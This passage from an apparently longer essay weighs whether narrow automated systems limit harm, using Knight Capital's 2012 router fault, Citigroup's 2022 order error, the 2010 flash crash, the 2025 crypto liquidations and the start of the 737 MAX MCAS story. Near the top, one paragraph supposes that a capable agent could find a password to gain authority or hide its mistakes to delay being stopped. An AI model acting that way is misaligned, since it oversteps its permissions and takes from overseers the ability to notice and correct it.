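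Scharre supports part of this reply. He expects operators to find simple systems in simple surroundings easier to predict, which helps them avoid using a system where it would fail. But he adds that difficult tasks and varied surroundings require more complex systems, and a single task can be difficult and involve varied surroundings.

The reply is less convincing about speed, because companies often build single-purpose software for its speed. A service that does only one thing can also spread harm widely if thousands of companies depend on it.

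Defenders have a better argument, which is that the formula treats its factors as fixed, but a capable agent with broad abilities might change them. It could find a password and gain more authority, or hide its mistakes so that people take longer to stop it. The damage would then no longer depend only on the power that people had deliberately given the agent. This is claim (c) again, and the research on industrial accidents does not refute it, because that research concerns equipment such as valves and pumps, which do not plan.

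In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) judged that the AI of that time could not threaten human survival because its capabilities and "scope of application" were too limited. But they thought that more capable systems could conceivably cause human extinction without being able to reason about everything.

To find out how much scope contributes to harm, researchers would need a sample of systems in use, including ones that never failed. They would record each system's tasks, permissions, speed, connections and losses, and how long people took to notice its errors. If the defenders of narrow scope are right, systems with fewer tasks should tend to have fewer permissions, fewer connections or quicker detection, and smaller losses as a result. Researchers could also compare narrow and general systems with the same permissions and connections.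 If the narrow ones still did less harm, scope would matter in its own right. If the difference disappeared, an organisation could get the same protection by restricting a general system's permissions.

Existing records of AI incidents cannot settle whether narrow scope limits harm. They include single-purpose systems, which is good evidence that narrow systems can cause harm. But the records rely on news reports and do not count the systems that worked, so they cannot show whether narrow systems fail less often. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", but capability is different from scope, since AlphaGo was highly capable and could only play Go.

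### A law based on use

The European Union's AI Act already classes some narrow systems as "high-risk", mainly because of what people use them for. These include software that only ranks job applicants or only decides who qualifies for public benefits. Providers must manage the risks of such systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Some organisations must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using one, and Hoffmann recommends such assessments to prevent integration harm.

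The Act does give some weight to narrowness. It exempts a system in these fields that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, but only if the system also poses no significant risk.

An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

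## Speed: the Knight Capital loss of 2012

On 1 August 2012, a computer program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made share trades that nobody had ordered for about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, and the mistake cost it more than $460 million (its first estimate was $440 million). The program did one job very fast, and senior staff noticed a problem almost as soon as the market opened. The case therefore helps show whether people can step in before a fast, narrow system does serious damage.

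The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The order settled the SEC's case against the firm, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### One job and eight servers

The program, SMARS, was an order router. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, other Knight software passed this "parent" order to SMARS, which split it into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. When the child orders had filled the parent order, SMARS had to stop sending them.

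Until 2003 Knight used a function in the router called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and halted when the order was full. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 the firm moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which left Power Peg unable to halt when an order was full. Knight did not retest the function, so it did not discover the fault.

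In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would open on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, so that "yes" sent the order to the new programme. On a server that still had the old code, "yes" switched on Power Peg instead. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and the firm had no written procedure that required it.

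When trading opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that these orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router.

The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while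 the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

This was an implementation error that was easy to test for. The router's main requirement fits in a sentence, and the SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. This fits claim (b), that narrow systems are easier to specify and test, but Knight did not run the test. Testing only the router's current functions would not have been enough, because the new code worked and the fault was in code for a function that Knight no longer used.

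### How much time people had

Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 per second. Its unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, reached $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second if they built up evenly.

The trades went into an internal account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account's total positions. At the average rate, the router passed that limit in about 0.8 seconds. No person could have reacted in time, and Knight had not connected the limit to any control that would stop the orders.

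The time people have to intervene depends on how much loss is tolerable and how fast the losses accumulate:

**time available = tolerable loss ÷ loss per second**

Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop the router, while the firm lost an average of about $170,000 per second. At that rate, they would have had to stop it within 59 seconds to keep the loss to a tolerable $10 million.

Speed accounts for only part of that delay. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account at the open but could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

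Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router kept trading while they looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural response to a fault that appears just after an update. This made the problem worse because it caused Power Peg to run on all eight servers.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened. Between 8:01 a.m. and the open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The missed server had caused these emails too, although they concerned different orders, meant for trading before the open. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During those 89 minutes, about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted, the router's speed did not prevent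 anyone from fixing the fault.

### A slower router or a connected limit

The table estimates how different changes would have affected the loss. It assumes that positions built up evenly and that the loss stayed at about 7% of their value, as it was in reality. Using 7% throughout probably overstates the smaller losses, because small trades move prices less.

| Case | Time to stop | Unwanted positions | Loss |
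|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Staff disconnect the router sooner | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| The router is 100 times slower | 45 minutes | $67 million | $4.6 million |
| An automatic stop at $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| An automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |

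A router 100 times slower would have lost Knight about 99% less if staff had still stopped it after 45 minutes. But a slower error is easier to overlook. If nobody had noticed until the market closed, the slow router would have lost about $40 million. People can take a long time to understand even a very large fault. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange accidentally ran its main and backup systems together and failed to hold opening auctions for more than 2,800 securities. The exchange did not know the full extent of the problem for nearly 90 minutes, according to RTTNews' *SEC fines NYSE $9 mln over 2023 trading disruption*.

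An automatic stop works at either speed, but it can interrupt legitimate business. Because Knight's account held trades from several sources, a stop at $2 million might have shut down the router on an ordinary day.

The SEC suggested a more direct control, which would compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer orders 10,000 shares, the router should never buy 10,001. This check could have caught the fault on the first overfilled order, without anyone having to choose a dollar limit. It was possible because the router had one job with a simple measure of completion. An office assistant with many different tasks has no single number to check. This is an advantage of narrow scope, but it only prevents harm if someone builds the check.

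Another of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a preset limit. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### The rule that Knight was already breaking

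The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule six months after the flash crash of May 2010. Since 2011 the rule has required American brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Brokers' controls must block any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and any order that looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicates another. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

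One purpose of the rule was to end "naked" access, in which brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without any checks. But the rule also covers a broker's own software, and the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a malfunction like Knight's. In its example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC required brokers to check orders before they reach the market, since even a prompt human response would come too late.

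Brokers originally had until July 2011 to comply. Three trade associations asked for more time to build the controls on credit and capital limits, and the SEC (2011) extended the deadline for some requirements to 30 November. Knight still had no firm-wide limit connected to its orders eight months after the extended deadline.

Knight's compliance staff believed the firm complied with the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router went wrong. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

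### The record since 2012

In a similar failure on 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour after introducing new trading software, according to the SEC (2015). Goldman's own controls failed, and it lost $38 million. It could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

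Other brokers had limits too loose to be effective. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock, Merrill's limit was 5 million shares per order, far above the stock's usual trading volume.

A sensible limit can also fail if some orders bypass it. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker whose software was supposed to pause any order larger than 40% of a stock's average daily volume. A coding error exempted one trading strategy. In January 2023 an order for 140,000 shares, nearly four times the daily average, got through, and the price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in less than a minute. Nasdaq cancelled 76 trades. The order was worth only about $18,000 at the original price, so little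 money was at risk despite the speed of the failure.

Such gaps are still common enough that regulators warn about them. *Market Access Rule*, part of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, exclude some types of order from checks, or lack adequate procedures for lowering a limit again after a temporary increase.

These cases cannot show how often the limits succeed, because an order that a limit blocks causes no accident to investigate. There is better evidence on how the checks affected trading. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the part of the rule that took effect in November 2011. It found that the checks delayed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Traders who post prices then had more time to update them when news arrived, and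 trading with them became cheaper. The study measured trading conditions, not the number of mistaken orders, but it suggests that a small delay for safety need not make markets work worse.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A mistaken order at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 shows how much individual limits can stop. British rules also require firms to prevent such orders, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces this one through the bank's systems.

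A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for quantity instead of the one for value. This created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked its size in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override.

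The automatic limits did better. "Hard" blocks, which traders could not override, removed orders worth $248 billion. Missing data and markets closed for a holiday removed another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day, and further controls suspended $163 billion of this after selling had begun. The limits stopped more than 90% of the mistaken order by value, but the remainder was still over 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and lost $48 million. A broad European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

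According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had one from 2013, but the London desk got one only 11 days after the mistake. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. The bank had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

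The algorithm's slow pace helped as well. In almost 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received, which gave the trader time to notice unexpected positions, find the mistake and cancel the order. Nobody else at the bank caught the mistake. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff called other desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

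The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time, but not how an order flowed through several of them. Testing that flow could have exposed the gaps in its controls. The authority, which supervises large British banks and investment firms, had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018.

Citigroup lost about $58,000 per second on average, a third of Knight's rate. At that pace it would lose $10 million in less than three minutes, so even an algorithm that spread its sales over a day could do serious damage before anyone intervened.

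## Market interaction: the 2010 flash crash and the 2025 crypto liquidations

The losses at Knight and Citigroup each began with a mistake inside the firm. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 hit the whole US share market, and the official account explains it without any program malfunctioning. A selling program and the programs that bought from it all followed their instructions, yet share indices fell 5–6% in minutes. This kind of harm comes from market interaction, in which several automated traders respond to one another's orders.

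Market interaction may also have added to the losses of October 2025, when cryptocurrency exchanges carried out the largest wave of forced sales in their history. One exchange publishes every forced trade, so a researcher could measure part of the interaction directly.

### One large order

In September 2010, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a joint report on the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of its summary. Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed shares down on the day of the crash, and many traders had withdrawn their standing offers to buy. This reduced liquidity, the amount that people can trade without moving the price much. The main market for betting on US shares as a whole was the E-Mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades on the Chicago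 Mercantile Exchange (CME). Offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its algorithm was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the firm had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

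High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of the market's volume. The selling algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had probably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes.

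The high-frequency traders then began trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The selling algorithm kept running until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause.

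By then the fall had reached individual shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, had spread it by buying E-Minis and selling shares. The sudden drop triggered automatic pauses in many firms' own trading programs. Staff at these firms had to judge whether the prices were real, how much risk they could take and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms reduced the amount they offered to trade, and many withdrew completely.

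Some shares then had no buyers anywhere near the normal price. Market makers, firms that must always quote a price, had left placeholder quotes as low as one cent or as high as $100,000, and orders began to fill at those prices. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many other trades at very low prices stood, so a person who had sold at half the normal price took the loss.

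### How volume can feed selling

The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) summarises the official account as a loop in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume made the algorithm sell faster. Whether such a loop fades or grows depends on how often each contract changes hands.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and an algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells adds one to the volume if the buyer keeps it, but 15 if fast traders resell it 14 times within the minute.

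| Minute | Algorithm's sales if buyers keep the contracts | Total volume | Algorithm's sales if traders resell each contract 14 times | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 2,115 | 41,700 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 3,755 | 66,300 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 5,970 | 99,500 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,989 | 8,959 | 144,400 |

In both cases the rule is:

**next minute's sales = 0.09 × (other trading + current sales × trades per contract)**

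Sales level off if 0.09 × trades per contract is below 1 and keep growing if it is above 1, so the tipping point is about 11 trades per contract. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how close the real loop came to that point. But the example shows why volume is a poor measure of liquidity. After five minutes the second market has 13 times the volume of the first, although no more investors want to own the contracts.

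The algorithm had no minimum price and no cap on contracts sold per minute, either of which would have interrupted the loop. Leaving them out was a specification error, because the design was wrong for a market with few buyers. A test in a normal market might not have revealed the error, because the loop may fade there, as it does in the first case.

### The dispute over the cause

The CME rejected the idea that one order had caused the crash. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running. Themis Trading, a brokerage, also thought a market should be able to absorb an order for 9% of its volume. It noted that the algorithm sold only 35,000 contracts while prices were falling, 17,000 of them passively, by offering contracts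 and waiting for a buyer to accept. Themis blamed the volume that high-frequency traders generated.

These percentages understate the order's size, because volume counts a contract each time it changes hands. According to the joint report, between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who were increasing them bought about 50,000. The difference of about 30,000 is less than the 35,000 that the algorithm sold. Other people might have traded differently without the algorithm, but its order was clearly large relative to what investors were buying.

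*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines the fast traders using records of every E-Mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. The firms that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large positions never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. When prices fell on 6 May, the relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings was the same as on the previous three days.

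Normal behaviour could still make the crash worse. A 2014 draft of the study concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Their programs often took the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved. This speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but on 6 May, when most of the pressure was to sell, it used up the remaining buy orders and pushed the price down further.

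This study and the joint report are not independent, because all four of the study's researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the report relied partly on their early analysis. Aldrich and colleagues provide a more independent check, since they used data on orders as well as trades. They found the official explanation consistent with the data, and built a simulation in which a large sell order in similar conditions could produce such a crash.

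In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year, though his plea does not settle what caused the crash. When Aldrich and colleagues tested this explanation, they found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They considered it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

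Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down, so a large seller in one market could reach only the buyers in that market. Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence of this breakdown in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. This explanation is compatible with the official account, as it helps explain why the order met so few buyers.

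### Price jumps too fast for people

Much smaller crashes happen often, and some last less than a second. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day.

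Jumps lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in financial markets in which large moves become rarer at a steady rate as their size increases. The pattern no longer held once the data included shorter jumps. People also need about a second to notice something and react. Johnson and colleagues concluded that on shorter timescales the market becomes an "ecology" made up only of machines, which cause frequent crashes by crowding into the same strategies.

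In the model, each trader looks at whether the last *m* price moves were up or down and chooses a strategy that has worked recently. There are 2^(*m*+1) strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders would average about 62 per strategy, so many of them would buy or sell at the same moment without coordinating. If *m* is 12, there are 8,192 strategies and few traders share one. Doubling the number of traders doubles the typical price swing when many traders share each strategy, but raises it by only about 40% when few do.

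The model fits the pattern in the data, but prices alone do not show who traded or why. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that testing other explanations might require data identifying the traders.

A simpler explanation has since gained support. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used nearly the same definition to study 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years, and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase is weak evidence of a trend, because 444 of the 2021 jumps were in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back.

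Henrichs and colleagues attribute most jumps to thin liquidity. The largest sudden moves in quoted prices tended to follow periods of little trading, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened before a jump. Most jumps came just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when traders cancel many orders. If the best offer to buy a share is $100 and the next is $99, a few small sales can use up the first and move the price by 1%. A person could trigger this as easily as a program, without a chain reaction between machines.

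This evidence is better than the 2012 study's because it includes a direct sign of liquidity. It counts against the idea that programs cause most jumps by crowding into the same trades. It does not rule out that programs cancel orders in response to one another, in which case their interaction would itself cause the thin liquidity. Henrichs and colleagues did not have complete order records, and they do not exclude other mechanisms. In May 2010 firms' programs did withdraw together, and in many shares this did more damage than the selling that started the crash.

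### Forced sales in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, an unexpected announcement of 100% US tariffs on Chinese goods caused cryptocurrency prices to fall. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that within a few hours, exchanges had force-closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts. Most of the positions were in perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a cryptocurrency's price with borrowed money.

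*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) explains forced liquidation with a trader who deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 that a price will rise. A 10% fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange closes the position once the price has fallen 9%. If the sale goes through at that price, $100 of the deposit is left to cover the exchange's costs. But if the price is falling fast and buyers are scarce, the sale might go through at 12% below the starting price. The position has then lost $1,200, and the exchange is $200 short. The forced sale also lowers the price slightly, which may lead the exchange to close other traders' positions.

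Exchanges keep insurance funds for such shortfalls. If a fund runs out, or nobody will buy the positions, most exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which scores each account by multiplying its percentage profit by its leverage and closes the highest-scoring positions first. A trader with a 50% profit and tenfold leverage scores 5 and would lose the position before one with an 80% profit and twofold leverage, who scores 1.6.

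On 10 October, the exchange Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging repeatedly and closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that profitable traders lost $45–52 million more than needed to cover the shortfall. This estimate depends on treating auto-deleveraging as a cut in traders' profits, whereas Campbell and colleagues treat it as a forced reduction in traders' positions. They mention an analysis that found many of the affected traders benefited, because they had bet on a fall and the exchange closed their bets near the lowest price.

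Campbell and colleagues criticised the rule for a different reason. It tended to close the chosen accounts completely and gave little weight to their leverage. Partial reductions that began with the most leveraged accounts would have reduced the exchange's expected losses.

Auto-deleveraging can also move risk from an exchange to customers who have hedged. Suppose a trader owns bitcoin on one exchange and bets against it on another, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the price falls and the second exchange closes the winning bet to protect itself, as it may under its rules, the trader is fully exposed to any further fall.

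### Whether the cascade fed itself

Hyperliquid publishes its forced trades, and Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used them to estimate how much further forced selling each dollar of forced selling caused. This number is the branching ratio:

**branching ratio = price fall per dollar of forced selling × forced selling per unit of price fall**

If the ratio is below 1, each round of selling is smaller than the last and the cascade dies out. At 1 or above, the cascade continues until few positions are left to close or buyers return. In the first half hour of the crash, $100 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced about $19.5 million of further sales. The ratio was therefore 0.195, its highest level of the day. At that ratio, an initial $100 million of forced selling would lead to total sales of about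 $124 million. At a ratio of 0.9, the total would be $1 billion.

The estimate suggests that most of the selling on Hyperliquid came from the initial shock and that feedback added a modest amount. Another calculation in the study implies a ratio of 0.12, since about 88% of the forced selling in the 16 hours or so after the crash began ($644 million of $733 million) took place in the first 30 minutes. This is weaker evidence because it counts all forced sales in the first half hour as part of the shock, though automated sales could have gone through many rounds in that time.

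Hyperliquid also had a backstop fund that took over failing positions without selling them on the open market. It absorbed about 63% of the forced selling. In the worst minute it took $576 million and left only $64 million for the market, which weakened the feedback when it was most dangerous. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a fund would have higher ratios, but nobody has measured this yet.

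The larger gap in the evidence is that the study does not measure feedback between exchanges. Forced selling on Hyperliquid, including what the backstop absorbed, came to about $2 billion, roughly a tenth of the total across all exchanges. A sale on one exchange lowers prices on others, where it can force more sales, which in turn lower the price on the first. Garcia Seuma says the cascade could have fed itself across the market even though it did not on Hyperliquid.

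As in 2010, liquidity disappeared when traders most needed it. During the crash, trades in six major cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid moved prices on average three to nine times more than usual. *Where does the criticality live?* examined seven crypto crashes for signs that a market was becoming unstable and found no measure that gave reliable warning. The usual signs in the price were missing before the two crashes that followed sudden tariff news, including this one.

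### Trading halts and price bands

If harm comes from many programs responding to one another, stopping one of them may not help. An exchange can instead pause trading for everyone. The CME's safeguard paused trading in the E-Mini on 6 May 2010, when waiting orders could have pushed its price too far too fast. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction that set a single opening price.

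The joint report credits this pause with stopping the fall. Aldrich and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which they call preliminary. Since the crash began, trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been appearing in the public record with a growing delay, so traders saw increasingly old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late trades began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues accept that the recovery may have needed both the pause and the labels.

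The pauses that individual firms had built into their programs protected each firm that used them, but together they removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. A pause by the exchange, by contrast, stops buyers and sellers together and gives them a common time to return. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using such short pauses more often, with coordinated reopenings.

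The United States already had circuit breakers to halt the whole share market after a very large fall, but the flash crash did not trigger them. From June 2010, exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes. This rule took effect only after trades had happened at bad prices, so exchanges began replacing it with price bands in 2013. A band blocks trades too far above or below the recent average price, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. Bands would stop a share from trading at one cent a few minutes after it traded at $40. They do not prevent most of the ultrafast jumps that Henrichs and colleagues studied, because a move of 1% or 2% stays inside the band.

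The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the open. SEC staff later counted nearly 1,300 halts in about 470 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they could not do this reliably while trading in the fund and some of its shares was stopping and restarting at different times. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Each halt followed its rule, but the halts interfered with one another, much as the trading programs had in 2010.

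Halts are harder to use in crypto markets, where the same currencies trade day and night on many exchanges under different laws. If one exchange paused, prices elsewhere could keep falling, and its customers might owe more than their deposits when it reopened. A halt may also harm an exchange that can stop its whole market. Campbell and colleagues describe how the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading and cancelled trades already made after a sudden price rise in March 2022. The exchange then faced legal challenges and lost much of the market's confidence.

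## Sensor trust: the Boeing 737 MAX and Patriot missile batteries

A narrow system can also cause harm by performing its task correctly on false information, whereas the programs in the flash crash mostly responded to real orders. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a sensor on each wrongly showed that the nose was too high. An automatic function with a single task responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and 346 people died.

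Sensor trust means acting on an input without independently checking that it is true. It contributed to the 737 MAX crashes and to three deaths in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries fired on allied aircraft. On a Qantas flight in 2008, false data got past the design's independent checks and more than 100 people were injured, but the crew landed the aircraft. These cases help to separate the safety benefit of extra sensors from that of limits on the automation's authority.

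### What MCAS did

The function on the 737 MAX was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The fullest account of its history is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published after an 18-month investigation.

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to modify its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one manoeuvre that regulators require, test pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the force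 should have changed smoothly.

Boeing added MCAS to correct this. It worked in three steps:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the reading was still too high afterwards, MCAS could move the stabiliser again.

When the sensor works, the angle falls as the nose comes down, and the sequence ends. A faulty sensor can keep showing a high angle whatever the aircraft does, so the sequence continues until somebody stops it.

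The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or ground equipment had damaged such sensors on American aircraft. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. Six months later another engineer told colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty, but in both crashes it kept operating.

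Boeing also gave MCAS more control over the aircraft during development. The first version could act only at high speed, and only if both the G-force and the angle of attack were above set levels, so a false angle reading alone would not have triggered it. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

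The limit applied to each activation separately, so the movements could add up:

**total movement = movement per activation × activations that the pilots do not reverse**

Two uncorrected activations would move the stabiliser 5 degrees. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column was by then too heavy to move. Under the original limit, moving the stabiliser that far would have taken nine activations.

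### Two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

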